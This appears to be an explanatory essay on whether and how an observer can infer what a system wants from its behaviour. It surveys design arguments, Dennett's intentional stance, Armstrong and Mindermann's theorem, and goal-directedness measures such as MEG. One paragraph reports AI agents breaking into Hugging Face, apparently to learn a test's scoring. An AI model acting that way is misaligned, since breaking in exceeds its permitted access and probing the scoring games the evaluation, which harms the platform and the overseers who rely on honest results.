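Lutz requires evidence for each background assumption, and requires whatever that evidence depends on to be among the assumptions too. This rules out inferring the designer's goals from the object itself, for instance by saying that the designer wanted cats to have holes in their fur where their eyes are. If we learned this by looking at cats, we chose the goal to fit the result, as the boy in the forest painted the target after shooting. The holes are then already part of *A*, so the designer adds nothing to the prediction.

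Some critics think Sober's restrictions go too far. *Where the Design Argument Goes Wrong* (2022) contends that they would also rule out clearly valid everyday reasoning. It instead rejects the biological design argument for conflicting with the evidence and failing to unify what we know.

The traveller's inference may be an example of such everyday reasoning, since nobody has independent evidence about these particular aliens. But Sober's requirement needn't exclude it, because we have evidence about makers in general. Millers, clockmakers and car manufacturers all use gears, though they want very different things. Applying this evidence to aliens is risky, but the traveller at least knows that the universe can produce intelligent beings who work with matter and limited energy.

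That knowledge would not help much with an all-powerful designer. Gears are useful to makers who can't move things by wishing, and durable metal to makers who can't replace broken parts effortlessly. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on assumptions about the makers' abilities as well as their goals. If their abilities were unlimited, instrumental problems would have no special solutions for the traveller to recognise.

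### Dembski's independent patterns

The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski argues that we can recognise design without knowing the designer's aims. He looks for "specified complexity", which something has if it is improbable and fits a suitable pattern. A long string of random letters is complex but not specified, the word "the" is specified but not complex, and a Shakespeare sonnet is both.

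Fitelson and colleagues summarise the procedure in Dembski's 1998 book as a filter. If an event is highly probable, an observer should attribute it to a regularity. Otherwise, the observer should attribute it to chance, unless it would be sufficiently improbable by chance and also fits an independent pattern. In that case, design is the remaining explanation.

Requiring an independent pattern guards against patterns made up to fit the event, but the filter doesn't take into account how probable the event would be if somebody had designed it. Fitelson and colleagues illustrate the problem with an urn in which either 10% or 1% of the balls are green. If the urn is large, the probability of drawing seven green balls in ten is about one in 114,000 with 10% green balls and about one in 860 billion with 1%. The result is very unlikely under both hypotheses, but one of them must be true, so it makes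 sense to compare them. The draw favours the 10% urn by about 7.5 million to 1.

In *What is Wrong with Intelligent Design?*, Dawes distinguishes three ways of arguing from specified complexity to a designer: eliminating the alternatives, generalising from known cases, and inferring the best explanation. Elimination requires a complete list of the alternatives. Before working gears were reported in nature in 2013, someone who thought only engineers could produce them might have ruled out nature too soon.

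Dembski also generalises from known cases. He says that whenever something has specified complexity and we know what caused it, an intelligence was involved. The obvious counterexample is evolution, which produces intricate things that suit their tasks, such as the planthopper's legs. Dembski denies that evolution can produce specified complexity, but a survey of known cases can establish this only if he first excludes the cases that biologists explain by evolution. An inference to the best explanation would have to compare design with evolution.

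Metanexus' *Another Way to Detect Design* gives a better reply to Sober. Suppose a long sequence of prime numbers arrives from outer space, but nobody has noticed that the numbers are prime. Observers can't say that design makes the sequence more likely than chance does until they spot the pattern, so the paper concludes that Sober's method depends on specified complexity.

Dembski is right that somebody has to notice the pattern, but noticing it helps because we think a sender might choose prime numbers, for example to attract the attention of anyone who knows arithmetic. If senders were no more likely to transmit primes than any other sequence of the same length, recognising the primes would not change the odds that there was a sender. Observers use the pattern to decide which comparison to make, but their beliefs about senders determine the result.

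Dembski also considers it a virtue that his method separates whether someone designed an object from how they made it. The traveller can be confident that someone designed the machine without knowing how the aliens forged its gears. But we still need to say what makers are likely to produce, just as the judges had to consider Caputo's party even though they didn't know how he had rigged the draw.

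Anyone searching for alien technology has to make similar assumptions. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by how much energy they control, and those that use the most would presumably be the easiest to detect. One of Yudkowsky's readers complained that this classification ignores technology's tendency to do more with less. If the reader is right, an advanced civilisation might use very little energy, and astronomers looking for enormous power stations could miss it.

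## Whether behaviour reveals what a system wants

The traveller and the astronomers have to start with assumptions about what makers want. A mathematical result from 2017 shows that they couldn't replace these assumptions with observations alone, however long they watched the makers, because behaviour can't reveal goals by itself. Yet people regularly seem to learn one another's goals by watching what they do.

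### Predicting a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. The physical stance is to calculate the move from the physical state of the computer's circuits. The design stance is to follow the program's instructions, assuming that the hardware works. Neither was practical for the best chess computers of 1971, so an opponent did better to take the intentional stance, which is to suppose that the computer wanted to win, knew where the pieces were and would choose a sensible move.

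The intentional stance rarely predicts a chess program's exact move, but it rules out most of the legal ones. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen of the legal moves in a typical position have any merit. If six of 30 legal moves are sensible, an opponent can ignore the other 24 without knowing anything about the program.

We can treat a thermostat in the same way, saying that it turns off the boiler when it believes the room is as warm as it wants. Dennett allows this, but he says the thermostat can have only about half a dozen beliefs, and even those are barely about heat, because the same device, connected differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering people, some geography (so that it expects Winnipeg to be cold in December), and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer.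 Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without a redesign, and so fewer ways to interpret its internal states. In his view, the difference between people and the thermostat is enormous, but only a difference of degree.

An observer who adopts the intentional stance has to start by assuming some of the system's goals, rather than inferring them from watching it. Dennett's rule is to attribute the desires that the system ought to have. For people, these include desires for food, comfort and survival. For creatures on another planet, he would work out what helps and threatens them, and assume that natural selection has made them respond suitably. The observer can revise these goals when predictions fail.

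### A useful description and a true one

An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, but that people can trick it into taking a worse one. Thinking of lightning this way helped to protect a water pump, though few people would conclude that lightning wants anything. A realist about beliefs and desires thinks that saying a chess computer wants something could likewise be useful but false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind accept that believing something centrally involves representing it in the mind, and that such states help to cause behaviour. If desires are also inner states, successfully predicting what a system will do by assuming it has a desire is evidence that it has one, but not proof.

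In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block similarly argues that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them would be intelligent because of how it processes information. He also describes a program of about 200 lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The program shows how readily people see a mind behind words, but it isn't a counterexample to Dennett's view, because Dennett requires a system's behaviour to be predictable reliably and in great detail, and people who deliberately tested the program soon found its limits.

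Dennett answers the realist with an example developed from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians can calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body, and so predict exactly how his fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They have still missed a real pattern if they don't see that he could have placed the order with different movements and had the same effect on the market. Dennett thinks that beliefs and desires describe patterns of this kind. *Real Patterns* compares them with centres of gravity, which are useful in physics. It contrasts these with Dennett's "lost sock center", the middle of the smallest sphere containing every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but has no use.

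The Martians do seem to have missed something. But that doesn't show that the broker's brain contains a separate part corresponding to his desire for the shares. Dennett agrees that this further claim needs its own evidence.

The dispute matters most for discovering a system's goals when two descriptions predict its behaviour equally well. A realist expects something inside the system to make one of them false. Dennett thinks two interpretations can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. He expected this to be very rare with people because their behaviour is so complex. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who pointed out that a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions.

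### A goal for every behaviour

Dennett noticed that someone could apply the intentional stance to the lectern in his lecture room. They could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This would correctly predict that the lectern stays where it is.

The same trick works for anything. Take a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. In symbols,

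*R*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) = 1 if π(*s*) = *a*, and 0 otherwise

where *s* is a situation, *a* is an action and π is the system's policy. A lectern, a drunk and a chess champion all maximise their own version of this function perfectly. So it tells us nothing about a system to say that it maximises some utility function.

In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, the physicist Inés Samengo (2017) finds a similar freedom in how observers divide up the world. She argues that we can attribute a goal to any part of it in which many different starting states lead to a few final ones. Her example is a gas in two connected chambers, with a tiny demon at the door who lets molecules pass only to the left. An observer who leaves the demon out of the description can say that the gas wants to gather on the left, but will make bad predictions if the demon stops working.

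Dennett dismisses the lectern because we already knew that it would stay put, and we chose its desires to fit. The trivial utility function has the same defect, since nobody can write it down without first knowing what the system will do. Formal measures of goal-directedness build on this idea by calculating how much a supposed goal improves our predictions. But they only help us choose between goals that lead to different predictions.

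### Bad at winning or good at losing

We have to infer beliefs and desires together, which Dennett illustrates with a man standing under a tree. The man's behaviour is evidence that he believes it is raining only if we assume that he wants to stay dry, and it is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if we assume that he believes it is raining and that the tree will shelter him. Dennett thinks we escape this circle because people's beliefs and desires are mostly the ones they ought to have.

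In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a theorem about a similar problem. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Such programs usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a program has to infer both what they want and how they choose.

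The theorem works as follows:

1. A reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it.
2. A planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness.
3. A planner and a reward function explain a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.
4. The observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Further watching can't add anything.
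5. For every reward function, there is a planner that explains the policy, namely one that ignores the reward and always produces π. So the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

The proof is almost trivial, but it leaves some disturbing alternatives. Suppose a chess player loses every game by making the worst move in every position. All of these explanations fit:

| How the player chooses | What the player wants | How well the player does |
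|---|---|---|
| Finds the best move for the goal | To lose | Perfectly |
| Finds the worst move for the goal | To win | As badly as possible |
| Makes these moves whatever the goal | Anything, or nothing | Depends on the goal |
| Finds the best move for the goal | To make exactly these moves | Perfectly |

Reversing both the planner and the reward turns the explanation in which the player wants to lose into the one in which the player wants to win. For any planner *p*, Armstrong and Mindermann define −*p* as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Reversing the reward as well cancels this out, so both explanations produce the same policy π, with −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

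Most people who lose at chess aren't like this player. Suppose a beginner takes undefended pieces but never looks more than one move ahead. The beginner can't be an expert at losing, because an expert would leave those pieces alone. But the same moves also fit someone who wants to lose, looks only one move ahead, and treats every goal as its opposite. McCarthy's point about long messages doesn't rule out this explanation, because he was ruling out unrelated solutions, and this one is a systematic reversal of the explanation that the beginner wants to win.

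Every explanation predicts the same moves, so an opponent who only wants to predict the beginner's play doesn't need to know which one is right, but anyone who wants to help the beginner does. Suppose an assistant can decide the result of the next game, and the beginner values the preferred result at 1 and the other at −1. Choosing the wrong result leaves the beginner 2 worse off than choosing the preferred one, while tossing a coin leaves the beginner 1 worse off on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result. If an assistant knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, the loss will be at least half the largest possible loss for some reward function.

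### Why simplicity doesn't help

A preference for simpler explanations, known as Occam's razor, counted against the bystander's story about the rigged coin, and it might seem to eliminate the strange explanations of the beginner's moves too. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it favours some of them. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, and reason as follows:

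1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can recover the policy by applying one to the other. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can add a few instructions to get the planner that ignores rewards, or the reward for making exactly these moves. Explanations that use either of them are therefore about as simple as possible.
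3. Reversing a planner and its reward also takes only a few instructions, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.
4. A sensible explanation also has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. The policy doesn't contain this information, so a sensible explanation is probably more complex than the ones that ignore or copy the behaviour.

Suppose describing the beginner's policy takes 1,000 bits. Saying that the beginner ignores all rewards might take 1,010, while saying that the beginner wants to win but has certain blind spots might take 1,100. If each extra bit halves the initial probability, the first explanation starts out 2<sup>90</sup> (about 10<sup>27</sup>) times as likely as the second. Watching the beginner play can't change this ratio, because both explanations predict the same moves.

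The first three steps hold for any programming language in which the necessary instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the fourth is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people find it hard to say what counts as a mistake. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to specify how much of each price was a mistake.

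The conjecture is less convincing for a strong chess program. The shortest description of its policy might be "search ahead and choose moves that lead to checkmate". We could call this the planner and set the reward to zero, but checkmate would still be part of the description. Simplicity can therefore show that winning matters to how the program chooses its moves, even if it doesn't settle whether we should call winning its reward.

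The reversed explanation, that the program always does the opposite of what it wants, is also less of a problem here than it looks. An engineer could rewrite the program to minimise a penalty instead of maximising a reward, and nobody would think that it now wanted to lose. Dennett argues that attributing beliefs to a system doesn't help us predict what it will do unless we also assume that it acts on them fairly sensibly. If he is right, the reversed explanation rests on a misunderstanding of what wanting is. Armstrong and Mindermann could reply that this principle is one of the assumptions they say we need, and that nobody learned it from observing chess games.

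### The assumptions that have to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we can't deduce them from observations alone. In the chess examples, some quite modest ones are enough to exclude the strangest explanations:

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| People usually get closer to their goals than they would by chance | A planner that treats every goal as its opposite |
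| What people want affects what they do | A planner that ignores rewards |
| People care about results more than about an exact list of moves | A reward for making exactly these moves |

None of these assumptions is about whether anyone wants to win at chess. Yet they suggest that the player who always makes the worst move wants to lose, and that the beginner who takes undefended pieces probably doesn't. So we can learn quite specific goals from behaviour, but only if we start with some general assumptions about goals. This fits the general-assumption version of Yudkowsky's thesis.

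The assumptions still don't distinguish a beginner who wants to win but can't see far ahead from one who just enjoys capturing pieces. We could point out a checkmate that requires giving up the queen and see whether the beginner plays it. Even then, we would be assuming that the beginner understood the advice and didn't follow it only to be polite. This is the kind of doubt that most affects ordinary judgements. We can dismiss the idea that our friends always act against their wishes, but it is much harder to say whether a friend who keeps missing the gym is failing to do what she wants or would rather stay at home.

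People often agree about such cases, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share normative assumptions. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. We can't avoid the difficulty by asking people to judge their own rationality, because their answers can depend on how we ask.

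Programs also need prior knowledge to infer what people want from their behaviour. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) describes a system meant for petrol stations with no attendant. In its example, a customer runs away after a stranger approaches. An observer can compare this with an earlier case, in which a customer ran from a burning car, and infer that this customer felt threatened. That inference is possible only because the observer already knows why the earlier customer ran.

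### Looking inside

To find out what a system wants, we can sometimes examine how it works as well as how it behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to consider this possibility. Alice has a full house that only one very unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he holds it. Instead of giving up the hand, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call.

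If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. Another would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. The code seems to show what she wants only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that. A programmer could have given it a misleading name, and brains don't come with labels. Dennett raises a similar problem for neuroscience. A theory of someone's brain might predict every sentence the person would agree with, but to decide whether those sentences were beliefs, we would have to consider how reasonable and consistent they were.

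Instead of relying on labels, an investigator could keep the cards the same, make Bob look nervous, and see whether the number inside the program changes. If the number responds only to the cards, it is hard to interpret as an opinion about Bob. Dennett's improved thermostat has this advantage, because its many connections to the world leave fewer plausible interpretations. The investigator still has to assume that the program uses the number sensibly, but that is a much weaker assumption than one about what Alice wants.

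Knowing how a system developed also helps. If programmers rewarded a chess program for winning, we have good reason to expect it to play for a win. But a system can end up with goals that differ from what it was rewarded or selected for. Armstrong and Mindermann reject equating human goals with what evolution favoured, because people clearly want many other things. Similarly, if capturing pieces led to victory in every training game, we couldn't tell from the training record whether the program was pursuing captures or wins.

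In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, working for the evaluation organisation METR, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how a test's scoring worked rather than stealing its answers. Either motive could have led to the same break-in, so the agents' messages and written reasoning were important evidence of which one they had. Interpreting that evidence still required assumptions about how the agents' words related to their goals.

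## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The METR investigators had to use their own judgement to interpret the agents' words. Other researchers have tried to replace such judgement with a calculated measure of goal-directedness, which is how well we can explain or predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. Because any behaviour fits some goal, every such measure has to include assumptions about which goals to consider and how a system would pursue them.

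### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a rule for reacting to inputs, such as "turn when there is a wall in front". An agent explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever best achieves it. Newton's laws are the better explanation for a thrown stone, because a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. For the part of AlphaGo that suggests moves, a mechanical description would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

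The method has four steps:

1. List the possible devices and the possible goals, and give each a prior probability.
2. Calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be for each device and each goal, allowing for occasional mistakes.
3. Average these probabilities over the devices to get *M*<sub>d</sub>, and over the goals to get *M*<sub>g</sub>, weighting each by its prior.
4. If agents and devices start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

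In their experiments, a triangle moved around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was in front of it, which still allowed about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. An agent wanted one of the four balloons. The published probabilities imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
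| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect one to the magenta balloon, because the blue balloon was much harder to reach. The random walk fits neither explanation well, but the calculation has to divide the probability between them.

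Assumptions about goals can reverse the result. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. This path favours an agent by about 700 trillion to 1 if agents can change goals along the way, but favours a device by about a trillion to 1 if every agent must keep the same goal throughout. The list of goals matters too. When the triangle followed the walls, an observer might have said that it wanted to avoid bumping into them, but the only goals on the list were balloons.

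### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with chance instead of with a device. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), where entropy is a measure of randomness. In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on before it moves.

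They calculate the score as follows:

1. Choose a decision (which way the mouse goes), an outcome (whether it gets the cheese) and a utility function, here 1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese.
2. For each average level of success the mouse could have, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy is the least committed one, because it assumes nothing about the mouse except how successful it is.
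3. Find which of these policies best predicts the mouse. A policy's accuracy is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did.
4. Subtract the accuracy of someone who thinks every option is equally likely.

In symbols,

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>*q*</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> (ln *q*(*D*) − ln(1/*n*<sub>*D*</sub>)) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, *q* is one of the least committed policies, *D* is a decision and *n*<sub>*D*</sub> is the number of options the mouse has. When there is only one decision, a least committed policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>β*u*</sup>, where *u* is the option's expected utility and β is how strongly utility affects the choice. If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random.

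Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction then has β = ln 2, which gives the two directions weights of 2 and 1/2, and so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Its accuracy is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random has an accuracy of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Accuracy of the best prediction | Accuracy of guessing | MEG |
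|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | −0.50 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Never | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because both patterns are equally unlikely by chance. MacDermott and colleagues say they could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance. That would only be a convention for labelling the behaviour, and it wouldn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which the fleeing mouse wants the cheese.

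The score ignores patterns that the goal doesn't explain. Suppose a mouse always finds cheese on its left but only 60% of the time on its right. It succeeds 80% of the time overall, so it also scores 0.19. Predictions that took the side into account would beat guessing by 0.36, but wanting cheese doesn't explain why the mouse is worse on one side.

Scores from separate decisions add up, so a mouse that makes ten such choices correctly scores 6.9. A high score may therefore mean only that the system had many decisions to make. The score is best understood as the amount of evidence that the behaviour isn't random with respect to a particular goal. It doesn't show how the system works, since a clockwork mouse built to turn towards the smell of cheese would also score 0.69. Orseau and colleagues' method would at least include "turn towards the smell" as a competing explanation.

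### When nobody knows the goal

Often an observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is. For example, someone might suspect that a program that recommends videos is trying to change its viewers' tastes, without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues then calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest:

MEG<sub>class</sub>(π) = max<sub>*U* in class</sub> MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π)

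If the only outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three utility functions to consider: cheese is better, no cheese is better, or both are equally good. The scale of the utilities doesn't matter, because doubling them all halves the best β and leaves the predictions unchanged.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in one top corner and must reach the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and scored an optimal policy for each goal size.

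| Squares that count as the goal | MEG for the actual goal | Highest MEG found in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal mostly falls as the goal gets easier, although it rises slightly at the end. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation is also lower for easier goals.

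The right-hand column stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the real utility function does. The figures in this column are averages over several runs of a search that can miss the best utility function, which probably explains why the first figure is lower than the score for the actual goal.

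Taking the highest score also lets the observer choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. Adding utility functions to the class can raise the score but never lower it. Orseau and colleagues have to divide their prior probability among the goals, so each goal they add takes some probability from the others. MEG has no such penalty, so the observer has to keep the class small to guard against goals invented to fit the behaviour.

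MEG also includes an assumption about which mistakes an agent tends to make. In a second experiment, the agent usually made the best move but moved at random 10% of the time. It scored only 2.4 for the actual goal, although the best utility function in the class scored 26.1. This is probably because the least committed policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to move at random beside the cliff as anywhere else. MEG can therefore greatly understate how strongly such an agent pursues its goal.

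### Why the system's own actions have to be left out

Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time and scores 0. But if we count the mouse's direction as an outcome, a utility function that rewards going left predicts the mouse perfectly, and the score rises to 0.69. This is the trivial utility function again. With a rich enough class of utility functions, any predictable system gets the highest possible score for taking the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goal-directedness towards other things, such as where the agent ends up. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

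A measure that leaves out actions misses goals that are about the actions themselves. Someone performing a dance, for example, wants to make specific movements, and that goal can't be measured from where the dancer ends up alone.

Restricting goals to outcomes doesn't always work, either. If the outcomes include the mouse's position at every moment, an observer can reconstruct its moves and reward it for being in exactly those places at those times. To keep the criterion external, the observer also has to limit how closely a goal may follow the path the mouse took. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. That would allow simple goals about actions, but it requires a measure of simplicity, which raises the difficulties Armstrong and Mindermann found.

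### Stones, black holes and different kinds of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their examples are variations on one about a mouse.

In the first, there is no cheese in the grid, so all strategies are equally good. They say that wandering therefore looks the same as pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as directed towards anything it can't influence. But MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any utility function it can't affect. If nothing the mouse does makes a difference, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is pure chance, so the score is 0 once chance is subtracted.

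Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. But a tie at 0 doesn't show that any of them is goal-directed at all.

Their second example replaces the mouse with a stone, which can't move at all. They accept that the theorem may already deal with it.

In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result depends on how we model the situation, because going left and going right could lead to different states with the same utility. The mouse scores 0 for reaching the black hole, because every policy has the same expected utility. The theorem as stated covers only systems with no causal influence on the outcome, so it may not strictly apply, but its proof requires only that expected utility is the same for every policy. If we also record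 which side the mouse entered from, one that always goes left may get a positive score, but for a different goal.

A score of 0 doesn't show that a system has no goal. A starving mouse in an empty grid may want cheese and still score 0. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, and say that MEG measures the evidence of a goal that a set of variables provides.

Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to describe a goal is much stronger. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. The same problem arises in CliffWorld, where the experimenters rewarded the agent for reaching any of four squares, but a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better. An observer who relied on the highest score would have described the goal too narrowly.

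MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if the mouse's choices can affect its hunger only through the cheese, the mouse scores at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving hunger. A high score for cheese therefore can't show that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake rather than as a means of relieving hunger.

An experimenter can tell some of these goals apart by changing the situation, for example by offering olives or feeding the mouse first, but several descriptions will still fit the results. This isn't unusual in science, and an experimenter who wants to keep mice out of a larder may not need to know whether they would also eat olives.

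In Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation, two mice respond to each other's actions. MacDermott and colleagues' causal models can't contain loops, so an observer has to use game theory, and the calculations soon become impractically large. That is a good reason not to trust MEG where many agents interact, but a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to calculate.

They conclude that a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system alone. They are right that the observer has to choose the outcomes and the class of goals. As with Legg and Hutter's reference machine, though, two observers who make the same choices will calculate the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to watch systems in realistic simulations, looking for signs such as persistence. That avoids naming a goal in advance, but to call a system persistent, an observer must have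 some idea of what it keeps trying to do.

### Many readings of the same system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a mathematical version of Dennett's idea and proves that every system has at least one interpretation as an agent. It describes a system only by how its outputs depend on its inputs. An interpretation consists of an imagined environment, which represents what the system believes, and a success signal, which represents what it wants. The interpretation is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once in that environment.

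Some of these interpretations are empty because any behaviour would succeed in the imagined environment. A stricter condition is that the system's behaviour must be better than every alternative. McGregor and colleagues show that a system can meet this condition exactly when its behaviour is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness. The observer can imagine an environment where the first departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. Even a lectern could then be interpreted as believing that it will lose everything if it moves.

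Requiring interpretations to stay consistent over time does not eliminate the strange ones. If a system is behaving optimally for some imagined environment, then after its next input and output it will be behaving optimally for a suitably updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also reason as if it had not yet succeeded, because if it had, nothing it did now would matter.

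The proofs are in McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which also considers systems with limited abilities. Suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off would mean leaving too early and never turning off would mean missing the exit, so the best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. Random behaviour can therefore be the single best policy for a system with no memory, so an observer working out which goals fit a system also has to decide what the system is capable of.

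McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to identify agents from behaviour, such as Orseau and colleagues'. The earlier method can still be useful, because Orseau and colleagues considered only four goals in their experiments, and "do exactly this or fail" wasn't one of them. The theorem shows that the prior is essential, because without it every deterministic system would pass as an agent. McGregor and colleagues agree that some interpretations are more useful than others, but say their mathematics doesn't yet explain which.

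Related work considers a system's internal states as well as its behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes asking whether how a system physically changes is consistent with its having beliefs and goals, rather than which description predicts best. But *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) had already found that several interpretations can be consistent with the same system, and that how it changes isn't enough to determine which is correct.

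*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) concludes that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference, a set of arbitrary choices such as where the system ends and its environment begins. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to a perspective and not to the system. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a train's speed also depends on a frame of reference and is still a fact about the train. However, physicists have a rule for converting speeds between frames, and nobody has one for agency.

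### Willing or able

MEG can't distinguish a system that doesn't care about a goal from one that isn't good at achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has to achieve the goal it has been given:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

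Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and a model that used its abilities fully would reach 18 cm. If the model averages 17 cm, its goal-directedness score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that isn't very good at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded, in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks. They ran each task 30 times with each number of blocks. In one task, the models had to build the tallest two-block tower without knowing the blocks' heights. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading was typically wrong by about 10%. Averaging four readings would halve the error, so a careful model would measure each block several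 times.

To estimate how well a model could do at the tower task, they first asked it to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Three other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes with random interruptions.

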